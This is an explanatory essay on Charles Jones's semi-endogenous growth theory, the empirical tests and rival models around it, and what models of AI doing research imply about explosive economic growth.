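# Charles Jones's semi-endogenous growth theory and what it implies about AI

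## What did Jones find in 1995?

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones set out in 1995, seeks to explain why incomes in rich countries keep rising over the long run. In the theory, growth comes from new ideas, ideas come from deliberate research, and the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Since researchers are people, that rate ultimately depends on population growth. But if AI systems can do research, investment can enlarge the research workforce, and population may no longer set the limit.

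Jones's theory is called "semi-endogenous" because it falls between two older approaches. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, long-run growth comes from technological progress, but the pace of that progress is left unexplained ("exogenous"). Around 1990, several economists built "endogenous" models, in which firms pay for research to make a profit and the amount of research determines the growth rate. Jones kept the profit-seeking research, but after comparing counts of scientists with records of growth, he rejected the implication that having more researchers makes growth permanently faster.

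### Ideas and machines

All these models rely on a distinction between rival and nonrival goods, which Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, took from public finance. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. A lathe is rival, but its design is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once. Skills are also rival, since an engineer can be in only one place at a time. Training a second engineer costs as much as training the first, whereas a design costs a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy. A design also remains usable after its inventor dies.

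Romer illustrated the consequences with the example of a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and 20,000 hours had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 200,000 of the larger drives a year. Doubling every input would then have tripled the firm's output, measured in total storage capacity.

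Suppose output is F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is all the rival inputs, such as workers and machines. Copying a factory doubles its rival inputs and its output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If better ideas raise output, F(2A, 2X) must be greater than 2F(A, X). Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It also explains why research needs some protection from competition. If a firm pays for its workers and machines at the full value of what each adds, it has nothing left to pay for the design, so inventors must be able to charge more than the cost of production, for instance under a patent.

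If the number of workers doubles and the number of machines stays the same, each worker has half as many machines but can still use every idea. Jones (2004) explains in *Growth and Ideas* that income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. A larger population can support more researchers, who find more ideas, which raise everyone's income. Economists call this effect of an economy's size on income per person a scale effect. Any theory that puts ideas at the centre has a scale effect in some form, and Jones objected to how strong it was in the first models.

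### The equation the first models shared

Three models dominated the field in the early 1990s: Romer's, one by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and one by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. In Romer's, A is the number of designs for new kinds of equipment, and a researcher's output of designs rises in proportion to the number already known. *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (Grossman and Helpman 1989, published in 1991) fixes the number of products. Research has a chance of improving a product, and each improvement multiplies its quality by the same factor. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, a successful project improves all products at once.

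With the detail stripped away, as Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows, the three share one idea production function, the equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

Ȧ/A = δR

Here Ȧ is the flow of new ideas, so Ȧ/A is the growth rate of the stock of ideas. R is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are. The ladder model fits this form because its growth rate equals the frequency of improvements times the logarithm of the step size, and the frequency is proportional to the number of researchers.

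In these models, income per person grows at the same rate as A in the long run. If a share s of a labour force L works in research, then R = sL and income per person grows at the rate δsL. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the growth rate permanently. This made the models attractive for policy, because a subsidy that moved people into research would raise s and permanently speed up growth. A country with a larger labour force would also grow faster, even with the same s. "A larger resource base implies faster growth," Grossman and Helpman wrote. This is the strong form of the scale effect; in the weak form, size raises only the level of income, not its growth rate.

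The economists who built these models avoided the awkward consequence by holding the relevant population constant. Romer fixed the stock of human capital (education and training), largely for technical reasons, and with R constant the equation gives steady growth. He also argued that human capital, not the number of people, is the right measure of scale, so the huge populations of China and India did not by themselves count against his model, though a rising number of trained researchers would. He acknowledged that unbounded growth depended on the form of the equation and was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose that form because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

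### The test

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, used a simple test of the assumption. If a lasting change in some quantity causes a lasting change in growth, but growth has shown no such change, then either the quantity has not changed much or something else has offset its effect.

Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 onwards and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Income per person grew by an average of 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987. The slope of the line did not visibly change despite electrification, mass schooling, a world war and the arrival of the industrial laboratory.

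The number of researchers, by contrast, rose strongly. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in 1950 and almost one million by the late 1980s. Japan had about 120,000 in 1965 and over 400,000 in 1987. The number also rose strongly in France and Germany.

Jones then compared these counts with the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. TFP is the usual proxy for the stock of ideas. It is a better measure than income here because the shared equation concerns only A, while income also grows when a country builds or rebuilds its capital, as Japan and Germany did after the war. TFP growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

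Some simple arithmetic shows how badly the equation fits. If 200,000 researchers produced growth of 2% a year in 1950, then every 10,000 researchers contributed a tenth of a percentage point, and one million researchers should produce growth of 10% a year. Income would then double every seven years instead of roughly every 35. If the number of researchers had risen from 200,000 to one million at a constant percentage rate between 1950 and 1987, the equation predicts that income per person would have multiplied about sixfold, but it roughly doubled.

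### How firm is the rejection?

Annual growth rates vary so much that even a century of data gives only a rough estimate of the average. Jones reports that mean US growth was about 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–87 than in 1880–1929, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88. That interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the growth rate, which seems to undermine any claim that growth stayed the same.

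The old equation, however, implies far more than a doubling. In the example above, growth ends at 10% and averages about 5% over 1950–87, roughly three points above its 1880–1929 average and well outside the interval. The test therefore rules out strict proportionality, but it leaves room for weaker links, such as one in which five times as many researchers add perhaps one point to growth.

In the other half of the paper, Jones tested an earlier family of models, in which growth depends on the rate of investment in capital. Investment in equipment had risen from just over 4% of national output to more than 7% in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, again without faster growth. Jones estimated that a permanent rise in investment affects growth for eight to ten years at most. A modest offsetting force would be enough to defend those models, but defending Ȧ/A = δR requires one that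 grows exponentially, at the same pace as the research workforce, for decades. Jones considered a steady unexplained decline in productivity as a candidate and called this "intellectually unpleasant".

Growth was less stable outside the United States. Of fourteen other rich countries in Jones's sample, six grew significantly faster after 1950 than between 1900 and 1929. War had badly damaged five of the six (all but Australia), and Jones attributed their fast growth to recovery. Japan's growth supports this explanation, because it jumped after the war and then declined slowly. The decline also offers little support for the older models, since the number of Japanese researchers was rising while growth fell.

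The delay between research and its payoff doesn't explain why growth failed to rise. Jones reported in a footnote that when he regressed TFP growth on the number of researchers, with or without lags, the long-run effect was zero or negative. A lag would also only have postponed the rise in growth. If the US count rose steadily, it had already doubled by the late 1960s, so even with a twenty-year delay, growth should have doubled by the late 1980s.

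Ideas also cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit for the test. French productivity, for example, depends on American and Japanese research as well as French. Jones agreed, but replied that pooling the countries doesn't change the result, because the number of researchers rose in every one of them. In his later *Growth and Ideas*, he put the increase in researchers across France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States at more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, although he had to estimate the numbers before 1965 for every country but the United States. Under the old equation, an eightfold increase would raise growth from 2% to 16%.

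Jones counted researchers, but he reports that real spending on R&D gives a very similar picture. Ha and Howitt, who are critics of Jones's own theory, confirmed the trend in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2006). They divided spending by the level of productivity, to allow for the rising cost of each innovation as technology grows more complex, and still found an upward trend over the second half of the twentieth century. They judged that Jones's observation had "effectively refuted" the first generation of theories, which Howitt had helped to build.

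Ha and Howitt report, however, that US research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of national output in every year from 1957 to 2000, with no trend. Jones had already noted in 2004 that the US share rises clearly if defence and space research are left out, and that the share rose substantially in most other large rich economies. This disagreement matters for choosing between later theories, but the original equation fails either way because R is the amount of research, not its share of output. An economy that spends a constant share of a growing output on research does more research every year.

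Official counts cover only formal R&D, but people also find ideas on shop floors and in small firms. If formal research partly replaced this informal work, total research effort rose less than the counts suggest. It would still have risen, because the labour force was growing, and under the old equation even that smaller rise should have made growth accelerate.

### What the finding leaves standing

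Jones's test rejects a scale effect on the growth rate, since the number of scientists rose fivefold and growth did not increase. It does not show that research has no effect on growth, and Jones did not conclude that. There is separate evidence that research causes growth; Ha and Howitt describe the strong influence of R&D spending on TFP growth as well established. The test also does not count against nonrivalry or the weak scale effect that follows from it. More researchers may still make a country permanently richer than it would otherwise have been, through a period of faster growth that later fades.

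The figures imply that each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell, in the United States to about a fifth of its 1950 level. In a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones rebuilt Romer's model to allow for such a fall. He let past discoveries help new research less than proportionally, with an exponent φ on A below 1, where the earlier models had exactly 1. In this model, growth would have slowed without the extra 800,000 American scientists and engineers.

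## Why does growth depend on population growth in Jones's model, and is the model right?

In the model that Jones rebuilt from Romer's, proportional improvements get harder to find as ideas accumulate. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the new idea production function as

Ȧ/A = R^λ A^(−β)

where A is again the stock of ideas and R the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If laboratories race towards the same discovery, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, and λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how fast proportional improvements get harder to find, and it equals 1 − φ in the 1995 notation. With λ = 1 and β = 0, growth is proportional to R, as in the old models. If β lies between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers, but too little for a fixed workforce to keep growth constant. If β is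 above 1, past discoveries make even the next absolute improvement harder.

In the rest of the model, output per worker is proportional to A. Population grows at rate n, and a constant share s of it works in research, so the number of researchers also grows at n.

### How population growth enters

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls toward zero, because each discovery raises A and so lowers Ȧ/A. If β is 3 and growth starts at 2% a year, income takes about 117 years to double, instead of the 35 it would take at a steady 2%, and then more than 900 years to double again.

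A growing workforce can offset the rising difficulty. On a path of steady growth, Ȧ/A equals some constant g, so

R^λ A^(−β) = g

The left side stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β. Since R grows at the rate n, R^λ grows at λn. Since A grows at the rate g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives λn = βg, or

g = λn/β

The growth rate of ideas moves towards λn/β from any starting point. If ideas are growing faster than that, research gets harder faster than new researchers can make up for, and growth slows. If ideas are growing more slowly, growth picks up.

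The population that matters for a country's growth is that of all the places whose research it can use, which for most countries means much of the world. Jones therefore does not expect the birth rate in Kenya, Japan or France to determine that country's growth rate.

Jones criticised the early models for needing an exponent of exactly 1, but his own model has one too, because it assumes that population grows in exact proportion to its size. He replies that population growth is a historical fact, which a theory of income can take as given. He also argues that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nothing comparable makes ideas grow in proportion to the existing stock. This is a good reason for the form of the population equation, but not for expecting the population growth rate, n, to stay constant or positive.

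### Why subsidies and schooling wear off

Solving the steady-growth condition for A shows that the stock of ideas and income per person are both proportional to R^(λ/β). If λ = 1 and β = 3, income per person rises with the cube root of the number of researchers. Population growth of 1% a year then raises income per person by 0.33% a year in the long run, so it takes about two centuries to double.

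If a research subsidy permanently doubles the share of people in research, growth jumps from 0.33% to 0.67% a year, then gradually returns to 0.33% as the extra discoveries make further ones harder. Income is about 12% higher after fifty years than it would have been without the subsidy, and about 18% higher after a century. The gain approaches 26%, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. Economists call this a level effect because it raises income permanently but growth only temporarily. The government could raise the share of people in research again, but not indefinitely, because it cannot exceed 100%.

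Schooling has the same limit. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, schooling keeps raising output only while people spend more and more years in school, and those years cannot exceed a lifetime. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, skills grow without limit, but only if children learn in proportion to what their parents know. A child whose parents are twice as skilled as another child's must learn twice as much in every hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this.

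### Where 2% growth came from

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, six times the long-run rate in the example. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, explained the gap by arguing that the US economy is far from its steady state, because schooling and the research share have been rising for decades. His 2022 review gives a rough updated breakdown:

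| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | The length of a life |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | 100% of the population |
| Better matching of people and resources to uses | 0.3 | No waste left to remove |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | 100% of the workforce |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None, while population grows |
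| Total | 2.0 | |

Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade, from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raises a worker's output by 5–7%. The share of the population in work rose from about 55% to 62% as women took jobs. Falling discrimination against women and Black Americans let more people do the work they were best at. This is the basis for the 0.3 points from better matching, a figure Jones calls very uncertain.

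Subtracting these three items leaves one percentage point of annual growth for new ideas. Jones assumes that λ/β is one third and that the labour force grows by 1% a year, so population growth contributes 0.3 points and the rising research share contributes the other 0.7. The data don't determine this split. If λ/β were one half, population growth would contribute 0.5 points. No one knows how much informal and foreign research to include, either.

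The conclusion that growth must eventually slow is more certain than the figure of 0.3, because four of the five sources of growth are limited, whatever their exact size. Education has already levelled off for Americans born in recent decades. The growth of US research employment slowed from 3.4% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1% in 2003–18.

The number of researchers is still far from its limit. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people, and women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016. Jones calculates that if development in China, India and elsewhere tripled the number of researchers, income would eventually be 44% higher, and that a sevenfold increase would raise it by 91%. If half of either gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

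If the population shrinks instead, the stock of ideas approaches a finite limit, and living standards stagnate while the population falls towards zero. Birth rates in high-income countries as a group are already below the level that keeps a population stable.

### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

The long-run growth rate depends on β. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether β is zero, as the early models assumed. For each technology, they divided the growth rate of some measure of performance by the research effort behind it. This gives research productivity, which should stay constant if β is zero.

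Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept up that pace, equal to growth of 35% a year, for decades. They added up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and found that sustaining the pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Steady growth with λ = 1 requires research effort to grow at β times the growth rate of the technology. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or nearly 7% a year, while chip density grew about 35% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2. This estimate is low despite the rise in effort because chips improved so much. Each doubling of density required only about 15% more research than the one before, but there were more than twenty doublings.

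Research effort in the US economy as a whole has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been flat or falling. From these figures, Jones estimates that β is roughly 3, so each time productivity doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep growth at the same rate. Estimates are higher, at around 6 or 7, for corn and soybeans, where yields rose steadily while the research devoted to them multiplied.

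The estimate of 3 for β assumes that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate one another's work and λ is 0.5, the same data give a β of 1.5. Long-run growth is unaffected, because it depends on λ and β only through their ratio, but the speed of adjustment changes. Growth takes about 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, and about two centuries if β is 0.2. A level effect that takes that long to play out is hard to tell from a permanent change in growth.

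### The rival explanation: more products

Other economists kept the old equation and explained Jones's finding differently. In the models that Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others published in the late 1990s, research improves each product line separately, so growth depends on the number of researchers per line. A larger population has more researchers, but it also has more people who can start a business with a new product, so the extra researchers are spread over more lines.

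If the number of lines is proportional to the population L, the number of researchers per line is proportional to sL/L = s, the share of people in research. Growth then depends on that share, so the number of researchers can rise fivefold without faster growth, and a research subsidy can raise growth permanently. Growth continues even if the population stops growing, though population growth still makes people better off by increasing the number of products.

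In his 1998 survey, Jones objected that this result requires exact parameter values. Suppose the number of products is proportional to L^κ. If κ is below 1, researchers per product line increase as the population grows, and growth accelerates as in the original models. If κ is above 1, each line has fewer and fewer researchers, improvement within lines gradually stops, and the remaining growth is proportional to population growth. The result holds only if κ is exactly 1 and β is exactly zero within each line.

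The objection is stronger in theory than in practice. If κ were 0.9 and population grew by 1% a year, growth that started at 2% would reach only about 2.2% after a century, too small a change to detect in the data. The product-line models could therefore be wrong about the very long run and still describe a century well. The evidence on β is a more direct problem for them, because Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls within single technologies and firms, close to the level at which these models assume it is constant. The spread of research over more products can't easily explain why a chip maker needs 18 times the research for the same rate of progress.

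### Tests of the two theories

Ha and Howitt compared the theories on data from the second half of the twentieth century and favoured the product-line models. Their main argument applies Jones's own method to his model, in which steady productivity growth requires steady growth in the number of researchers. From 1953 to 2000, the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds, both in the United States and in the five largest rich economies combined, but US productivity growth did not fall nearly as much.

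They also tested for cointegration, which means checking whether two series that drift upwards keep returning to a fixed relation. Jones's model implies such a relation between productivity and research input, and they did not find one, which counts against his model. The product-line models imply one between research spending and national output, and the test gave strong evidence for it. But this second result does little to separate the theories, because in Jones's model research spending also keeps pace with output once the research share settles down.

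In a third exercise, Ha and Howitt used each theory to forecast productivity beyond the years they had fitted it to. Jones's model did much worse than the product-line model because it kept predicting a slowdown that had not come by 2000. Within the fitted years, the product-line model was not much better than Jones's.

These results are hard to reconcile with a β of 3, because growth should then respond within a decade or two when the number of researchers rises more slowly. A smaller β would allow a longer delay. The choice of end date also matters. Jones notes that US productivity growth has slowed since about 2003, as his model would predict after a long decline in the growth of research. One slowdown, which may have other causes, isn't enough to decide between the theories, but it weakens a test that relied on there being no slowdown.

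### Is it ideas or growth that has become harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from growth in productivity, crop yields or chip density, so anything that stops good ideas from raising output also looks like a fall in research productivity. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) used patents as a measure of ideas instead. It linked US patent records to Census Bureau data on all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, then examined separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth.

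Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, as did breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, it later obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that their own patents and hiring do not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out.

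Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Rising Returns to R&D* without relying on patents. They found that in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, a given increase in a firm's research came to raise its productivity much more. They also concluded that research results become obsolete faster as rivals overtake them. If so, firms may be finding more than before but benefiting for less time, so national productivity growth need not speed up.

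Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article on the first version of the patent study, blames markets. It cites evidence that less productive US firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that lagging firms have become slower to catch up with the leaders in their industries. It gives the example of a new seed, which can't raise crop yields if farmers never plant it, however good the research was.

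This work makes it doubtful that ideas getting harder to find explains the whole fall in measured research productivity. But patents are only some of the ideas that matter, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the firms' own patents account for only about a quarter of their total sales growth over the four decades. The data also start in 1977, when the number of researchers had already been rising for decades without faster growth. To explain the whole record, markets would have had to get steadily worse since the 1930s, about as fast as research expanded. Moore's Law is even harder to explain this way, because the industry brought denser chips to market on schedule and still needed 18 times the research effort.

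A β of zero therefore looks unlikely, but 3 may be too high for the economy as a whole if failing markets have hidden part of what researchers achieved. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, a β of 1 instead of 3 would mean long-run growth of 1% a year instead of 0.33%, and permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually double income instead of raising it by 26%.

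## What changes if AI can do the research?

In Jones's model, the supply of researchers depends on the birth rate, which research does not raise. But a richer economy can buy more machines, which economists call an accumulable input because investment can increase their supply. If machines can do research, their ideas raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more machines. This loop requires machines that can do the same research as people, but they don't have to do it better.

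### When output produced more people

For most of history, a similar loop ran through people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled a world in which technology limits how many people the land can support. An invention such as farming makes people better off for a while, then their numbers rise and income per person falls back to where it was. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Since population keeps pace with technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size:

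Ṗ/P = cP

where P is population and c is a constant. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date. Growth of this kind, with a rate that keeps rising until the equations reach infinity, is called explosive.

The record fits surprisingly well. In 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by less than 0.005% a year. Around AD 1 there were 170 million, and growth was about 0.06%. By 1800 there were 900 million, and growth was 0.6%. By 1960 there were 3 billion, and growth had reached 2%. In Kremer's regressions on the whole period, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth. The oldest figures are rough estimates from archaeology, but Kremer also found that among regions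 isolated from one another, those with more land, and so more people to begin with, developed technology faster.

In 1960, Kremer recounts, Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers extended the pattern and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked in the 1960s. Kremer argues that technology eventually advanced faster than population could grow, so incomes rose, and people with high incomes have fewer children. After that, extra output no longer led to more researchers.

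Diminishing returns to ideas weaken this older loop but don't necessarily stop it. In Kremer's more general version, with λ = 1, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(1−βℓ), where ℓ is land's share of income. If β is 3 and ℓ is 0.1, the exponent is 0.7 and growth still accelerates. If ℓ is one third, the exponent is zero and the growth rate is constant. Land limits growth because neither people nor inventions can make more of it. With AI, the tasks that only people can do limit growth in a similar way.

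### When machines do part of the research

Jones worked out the effect of partial automation in his 2022 review, using a model of tasks that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Machines do a share f of the tasks in research and people do the rest. With K for the stock of machines and λ = 1, the idea production function becomes

Ȧ/A = K^f R^(1−f) A^(−β)

People still make all the goods, so output is proportional to A times the population. If the economy invests a constant share of output, the stock of machines eventually grows as fast as output, at the rate g + n. The number of human researchers grows at n. Total research input therefore grows at f(g + n) + (1 − f)n, which simplifies to n + fg. Steady growth requires research input to grow at βg, as before, so n + fg = βg and

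g = n/(β − f)

The term fg is the feedback from ideas to machines and back to ideas. Its strength depends heavily on β, as the long-run growth rates for population growth of 1% a year show:

| Share of research done by machines (f) | Growth if β = 3 | Growth if β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| 1/3 | 0.38% | 3% |
| 1/2 | 0.40% | 6% |
| 2/3 | 0.43% | Explosive |
| 1 | 0.50% | Explosive |

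If β is 3, long-run growth would rise only from 0.33% to 0.5% even if machines took over all research. But with a β of two thirds, growth explodes once machines do two thirds of the research, even though people still do the rest and make all the goods. Below that threshold, automation multiplies the contribution of population growth but can't replace it, so long-run growth is still zero if n is zero.

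Jones points out a problem with this result. Computers, lasers and DNA sequencing machines have been taking over research tasks for a century or more, yet growth in the United States has not risen. Growth might have slowed without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened, but he concludes that the account is incomplete.

### When machines also make the goods

In the calculation above, the need for people to make goods ties output, and so investment, to population. Suppose instead that machines do all the work in both research and production. Output is then AK. If the economy invests a share s of output and machines don't wear out,

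K̇ = sAK and Ȧ = A^(1−β)K

Even without new ideas, the stock of machines grows at the constant rate sA, because machines make machines. If machines worth $100 produce $25 of output a year (A = 0.25) and the economy reinvests a fifth of that (s = 0.2), the stock grows by 5% a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this literature, concludes that automating production alone would have dramatic effects.

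Automating research as well makes growth explosive for any finite β. The research workforce now grows at the growth rate of machines, sA, instead of at n. A workforce that grows exponentially keeps finding ideas however large β is. But unlike n, which was fixed, sA rises with every idea, so the workforce grows faster, which makes ideas grow faster and raises sA again.

A larger β delays the explosion. The economy moves towards a path on which the growth rates of machines and ideas rise in a fixed proportion. On that path, machines grow 1 + β times as fast as ideas. The growth rate of machines is sA, so it increases at the same rate as A. If it starts at g₀, it reaches infinity after

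(1 + β)/g₀

years. As an illustration, take machines that initially grow by 5% a year. The date of the explosion is 80 years away if β is 3 and 24 years away if β is 0.2. With a β of 3, the growth rate of machines takes 40 years to double to 10%, and another 20 years to reach 20%. Full automation could therefore be followed by decades in which growth was high but not spectacular.

Few economists take the infinity literally. Jones notes that if there is a best possible technology, the economy reaches it in finite time, and output then grows at a constant rate as machines build more machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares explosive equations to the exponential equation for population growth, which is accurate early on but fails once the population gets crowded. An explosive equation could likewise be accurate over an enormous range of technology and then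 fail before the date when it reaches infinity.

### How much automation is enough?

AI may take over some fields of research long before others, and progress in one field can speed up another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended Jones's model to several fields. Two have a special role. Better chips (hardware) and more efficient AI programs (software) both increase the amount of machine research that a given sum of money buys. With λ = 1, a simplified version of their condition for explosive growth is

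f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/β_G + f_Y > 1

Here f_S, f_H and f_G are the shares of research that machines do in software, hardware and all other fields. Each field has its own β. The last term, f_Y, is the share of goods production that machines do.

If the effective number of machine researchers rises by 1 per cent, software research effort rises by f_S per cent. As with any level effect in Jones's model, this eventually makes software f_S/β_S per cent more efficient, so the number of researchers the same chips can run rises by the same percentage. The hardware term works in the same way, through chips that do more computing for the same cost. Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop.

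The other two terms belong to an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more chips. Research in other fields raises output by f_G/β_G per cent, and machines in production raise it directly by f_Y per cent. If the four terms add up to more than 1, a 1% increase in machine researchers leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and so on without end. If they add up to less than 1, each increase is smaller than the last.

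The same condition gives the results for a single field of research. If machines do research but make no goods, the sum exceeds 1 when f is greater than β. If machines make all the goods, f_Y is 1, so any automated research raises the sum above 1.

Davidson and colleagues' thresholds are low, except for software on its own:

| Where machines take over tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
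| Everywhere | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100%, and then only borderline |

These thresholds reflect a β of about 0.2 for hardware, 1 for software and 3 or slightly less for the rest of the economy. Because 1/0.2 is 5, each percentage point of automation in hardware research counts five times as much as one in software, and about fifteen times as much as one in other fields. For software and hardware together, the sum is 6f, which reaches 1 at 17%. (For automation everywhere, the simplified condition gives just under 14%, not 13%.)

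Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, simulated output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware 0.25, and everything else about 0.07. Software research alone would put the economy on the borderline, and automating 5% of chip research takes it well past that point.

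The low thresholds depend mostly on the β for hardware, which comes from the history of Moore's Law. Moore's Law tracks how many transistors fit on a chip, not how much computing a dollar buys, and future improvements may be harder to find. If β for hardware were 1, the threshold would rise from 20% to 100% for hardware alone, from 17% to 50% for hardware and software together, and from 13% to about 30% for automation everywhere. Jones's objection is also stronger here. Computers have done much of the work in chip design for decades, so if automating a fifth of the work were enough, growth should perhaps have taken off already. One possible answer is that the remaining human tasks hold research back more than this condition allows.

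### Could software research be enough on its own?

Software deserves separate attention because it can improve without new factories. Even with a fixed number of chips, more efficient programs allow more AI researchers to run at once. Ord shows what this does to Jones's equation. If AI does all the research, the workforce is the amount of computing C multiplied by its efficiency A, so R = CA and

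Ȧ = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is explosive if the exponent on A is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. When β is 1, software research is on the borderline if there is no duplication (λ = 1), but progress slows down if λ is 0.8.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the test in plainer terms. Progress accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once each time the total research ever done doubles. The number of efficiency doublings is λ/β, which researchers estimate much as they estimated β for chips. A β of 1 means that software has improved about as fast as the research behind it has grown.

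Both growth rates are hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses one simple measure, the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. That fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. But estimates of the pace of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli's own central estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With λ = 1, that puts β at about 0.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 2.2.

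Tadepalli then simulated AI research with the number of chips and people held fixed, while allowing for tasks that AI can't yet do. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations. It never did so in the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest 20%. The 49% figure therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency gains.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI already helps its developers enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They measured the capability of models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, and calculated that each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for that to happen. From engineers' reported gains, they roughly estimated that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. By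 September 2026, then, AI was not yet improving software research enough for progress to accelerate in this way. But the figure has been rising, and the estimate is so rough that its error could easily be as large as the gap.

### How fast is the AI workforce growing?

If AI does the research, the counterpart of population growth is growth in the number of AI copies that the world's chips can run. That number rises when companies install more chips, when newer chips run AI faster, and when better software needs less computing for the same work. Tadepalli describes the efficiency gains as population growth for automated researchers.

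In November 2026, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI that AI agents could do 4.6 times as much work on the world's chips as they could a year earlier (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year, and most of the difference came from newer chips that are better at running agents. A human population that grows by 1% a year needs about 150 years to grow 4.6-fold.

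*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or billions using cheaper ones, compared with fewer than 10 million human researchers.

Growth of 4.6-fold a year shouldn't replace n in Jones's formula, though, because most of these agents will do work other than research, and some of the growth comes from companies spending a growing share of their income on chips. That share can't rise indefinitely, so its rise produces a level effect, as the rising share of Americans in research does, although possibly a very large one. Once spending on chips grows no faster than the economy, the AI workforce can keep growing quickly only if chips and software keep improving, and each has its own β.

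A copy of an AI model adds less than another human researcher of the same ability would. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to try the same approaches, so they are likely to duplicate one another's work more than people do. In Jones's equation, this means a lower λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many copies produce only ten times the flow of ideas.

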